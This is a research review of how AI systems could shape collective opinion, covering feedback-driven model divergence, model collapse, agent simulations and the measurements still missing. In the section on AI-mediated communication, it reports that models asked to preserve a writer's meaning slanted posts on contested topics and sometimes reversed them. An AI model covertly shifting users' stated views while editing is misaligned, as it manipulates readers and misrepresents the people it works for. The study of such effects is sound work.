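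The diversity score also measures which ideas people bring up, not what they believe. Someone who asks ten questions about abortion, from every side of the debate, could get a low score without becoming more certain. The study did not examine users' or models' estimates of majority opinion.

### Separate audiences, separate models

Lock-in assumes everyone learns from the same AI. If people choose chatbots that fit their politics, feedback could instead make the models diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then trained pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans,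 and the other from an audience with the reverse split.

The paired models later gave different answers to 12 to 41% of unseen survey questions on which the parties strongly disagree, depending on the model family. In a smaller test, separate feedback led to different answers on 31.9% of questions, but pooling the feedback reduced this to 3.8%. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and the questions measured the models' own preferences, not their estimates of majority opinion. If those estimates changed in the same way, Democrats and Republicans could get different answers about what the same public thinks.

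### When a chatbot edits people's posts

A chatbot can also change the balance of opinion online when people ask it to improve their writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested subjects and told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning. Software then judged whether each text was for or against the subject, and how strongly.

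The table shows how often that judgement reversed when Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote Twitter posts.

| Subject | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
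| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

In one case, a small Llama model turned a post calling abortion murder into one with a pro-choice hashtag. Some of the other changes may be errors by the software, which was right on 82% of human-written posts on feminism and 87% of posts overall. Random errors alone would not explain why posts on feminism changed so much more often in one direction. Some models also missed sarcasm. One rewrote a mocking post about melting ice as a sincere call for climate action.

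Tsirtsis and colleagues left complete reversals out of their main analysis because a user would probably notice them. The remaining posts still shifted. Gemma made them more favourable on every subject except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The models' answers to direct questions did not reliably predict these shifts. Their answers about atheism were positive, but they tended to make users' posts about it less favourable.

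To see how this could affect a population, the researchers extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model so that people see their friends' opinions only after an AI has edited them. In the simplest version, each edit moves an opinion part of the way towards a fixed point. Average opinion then settles at the value given by the feedback formula above, with the size of each move replacing the synthetic share s and the fixed point replacing b. The AI acts like an extra friend whom everyone has and whose opinion never changes.

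Repeated rounds of edits can shift opinion more than a single round. If people give their friends' posts a weight of 0.8 and every edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way towards full support, one round moves average opinion from 0.30 to 0.37. After many rounds it reaches 0.50, a shift almost three times as large. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with 60% set to always use Gemma, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of edits. It was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

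Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that AI editing tools can steer collective opinion. They showed that the language models they tested slant posts when editing them, but they only calculated how that slant would spread through a population. The calculation assumes how stubborn people are and that users accept every edit. They did not measure whether readers changed their minds. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its post-improvement tool, which was their main real-world example.

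They also found that one line in a developer's instructions can create a slant. X uses Grok to explain posts, and the feature's published instructions include a request to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". The researchers had Grok explain 78 old posts about abortion. It supported the view in pro-life posts more often than the view in pro-choice posts, and without that line the difference was no longer statistically significant.

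Edited posts could distort a later model's majority estimates even if no reader changed their mind. If a population were evenly divided over feminism and everyone published their post as edited by GPT-5.6 Luna, 59% of the posts would be favourable at the rates in the table. If only a tenth of posters used the model, the figure would be 51%. There would be no bots to detect, because every post would come from a real person with an opinion on the subject.

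### How rare views disappear from training data

*Model collapse* is the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a late stage, in which output becomes narrow and repetitive.

Chance alone can remove a rare view. Suppose 1% of people hold a view, and a model produces 100 texts that reflect opinion perfectly on average. There is a 37% chance that none of the texts expresses that view. In that case, a new model trained only on those texts could not learn that the view exists. Larger samples slow this loss but don't stop it. If every generation learns only from a random sample of the previous one's output, the process resembles the voter model without stubborn agents, and eventually only one view remains.

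Unlike a campaign, random losses favour no view on average, but they make whichever view prevails look more dominant than it is. Post-training also reduces variety, so rare views could disappear faster than they would by chance alone.

Adding human-written text in every generation limits the damage, because it can bring back views that the previous model lost. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data, but that accumulating real data in the training set can mitigate it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), researchers have proved that mixing in real data helps many kinds of statistical models, though most of these are far simpler than a chatbot.

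*Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is called "strong" model collapse, but it is a much milder problem than losing most of what earlier models knew. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that accumulating data prevents collapse but doesn't make models better from one generation to the next.

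The human text also has to be recent if a model is to estimate current majority opinion. Developers could avoid most machine-written text by relying on pages from before 2022, but the model's estimates would then reflect what people thought at that time. Newer text is more informative about current opinion but harder to verify as human. Human text also preserves only the views it contains, so it can't restore opinions that people were afraid to publish.

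### Simulated people who agree too easily

Some researchers replace the equations with language-model agents that discuss a subject in ordinary language. Unlike the equations, these agents can respond to arguments, but they also tend to agree for reasons that may have little to do with why people agree.

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss whether a ship remains the same after all its parts are replaced. In almost every setting, the agents came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship is the same or that it is different. The wording therefore mattered more than any view the agents had about the ship.

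Other simulations show a similar drift:

- In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), agents moved towards support for vaccine mandates even when the researchers had included no biased agents to persuade them.
- In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), disagreement about bitcoin fell by about three quarters, but the groups did not settle on the value that DeGroot's model predicts.
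- In *AI Consilium* (2026), models playing panels of medical specialists reviewed shared reports. Of 1,836 reports that at least one specialist initially disputed, 96.4% ended with unanimous acceptance. Some of this may be justified, since the panels could revise a report before accepting it.

Agents don't always reach agreement. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had groups of ten agents try to settle on one of ten meaningless labels. Without a record of earlier rounds, none of 45 groups ended in agreement. With one, Qwen2.5-7B agents ended in agreement in all 18 runs, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B agents in only six. When the software mostly paired agents with similar preferences, mixed groups usually stayed divided.

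An agent simulation can therefore produce consensus or division depending on the model, its memory and which agents interact. Before attributing a result to a synthetic crowd or an AI authority, researchers should run the same agents without it. They should also reverse the wording of the question, as Cau and colleagues did, and check whether the group still ends up on the same side.

### What experiments still need to measure

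The formulas depend on numbers that nobody has measured for majority estimates. How much each number matters depends on the others. At k = 0.2, raising the synthetic share from 10% to 20% increases actual support by less than 2 percentage points. With a synthetic share of 10%, raising k from 0.7 to 0.9 increases actual support from 43% to 63%.

| Quantity | Closest existing evidence | What is missing |
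|---|---|---|
| Deference to the model (k) | Experiments that told people true survey results | How far people's own opinions follow a chatbot's majority estimate |
| Private conviction | Tests of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small groups | How firmly people hold political views over months or years |
| Synthetic share of the texts (s) and the side they support (b) | Estimates for the web as a whole | Figures for individual political questions |
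| The model's response to synthetic text | Experiments with brands and facts | How far its majority estimate moves |
| Double counting | The trust matrix of Qiu and colleagues | Whether people allow for the fact that a chatbot may be repeating their own side's posts |
| Acceptance of edits | The changes in stance measured by Tsirtsis and colleagues | How often people publish an edit that changes their meaning |
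| Willingness to post | The Reddit study of announced majorities | Whether people who think they are in the minority write less |
| Length of a round | Release dates of new models | Whether a changed opinion lasts until the next model learns from it |

A laboratory experiment could measure several of these together. One group of participants would write posts about an unfamiliar local dispute, and a model would estimate majority opinion from those posts, with or without synthetic ones added. A second group would read the estimate, report their opinions and write the posts for the next round. Suppose that 30% of people initially support the proposal, that a tenth of the posts are synthetic and all of those support it, and that the model estimates support by counting posts. With k = 0.8, support in the next three groups would be 36, 40 and 43%. With k = 0.2, it would be 31, 32 and 32%, so three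 rounds could be enough to tell strong deference from weak.
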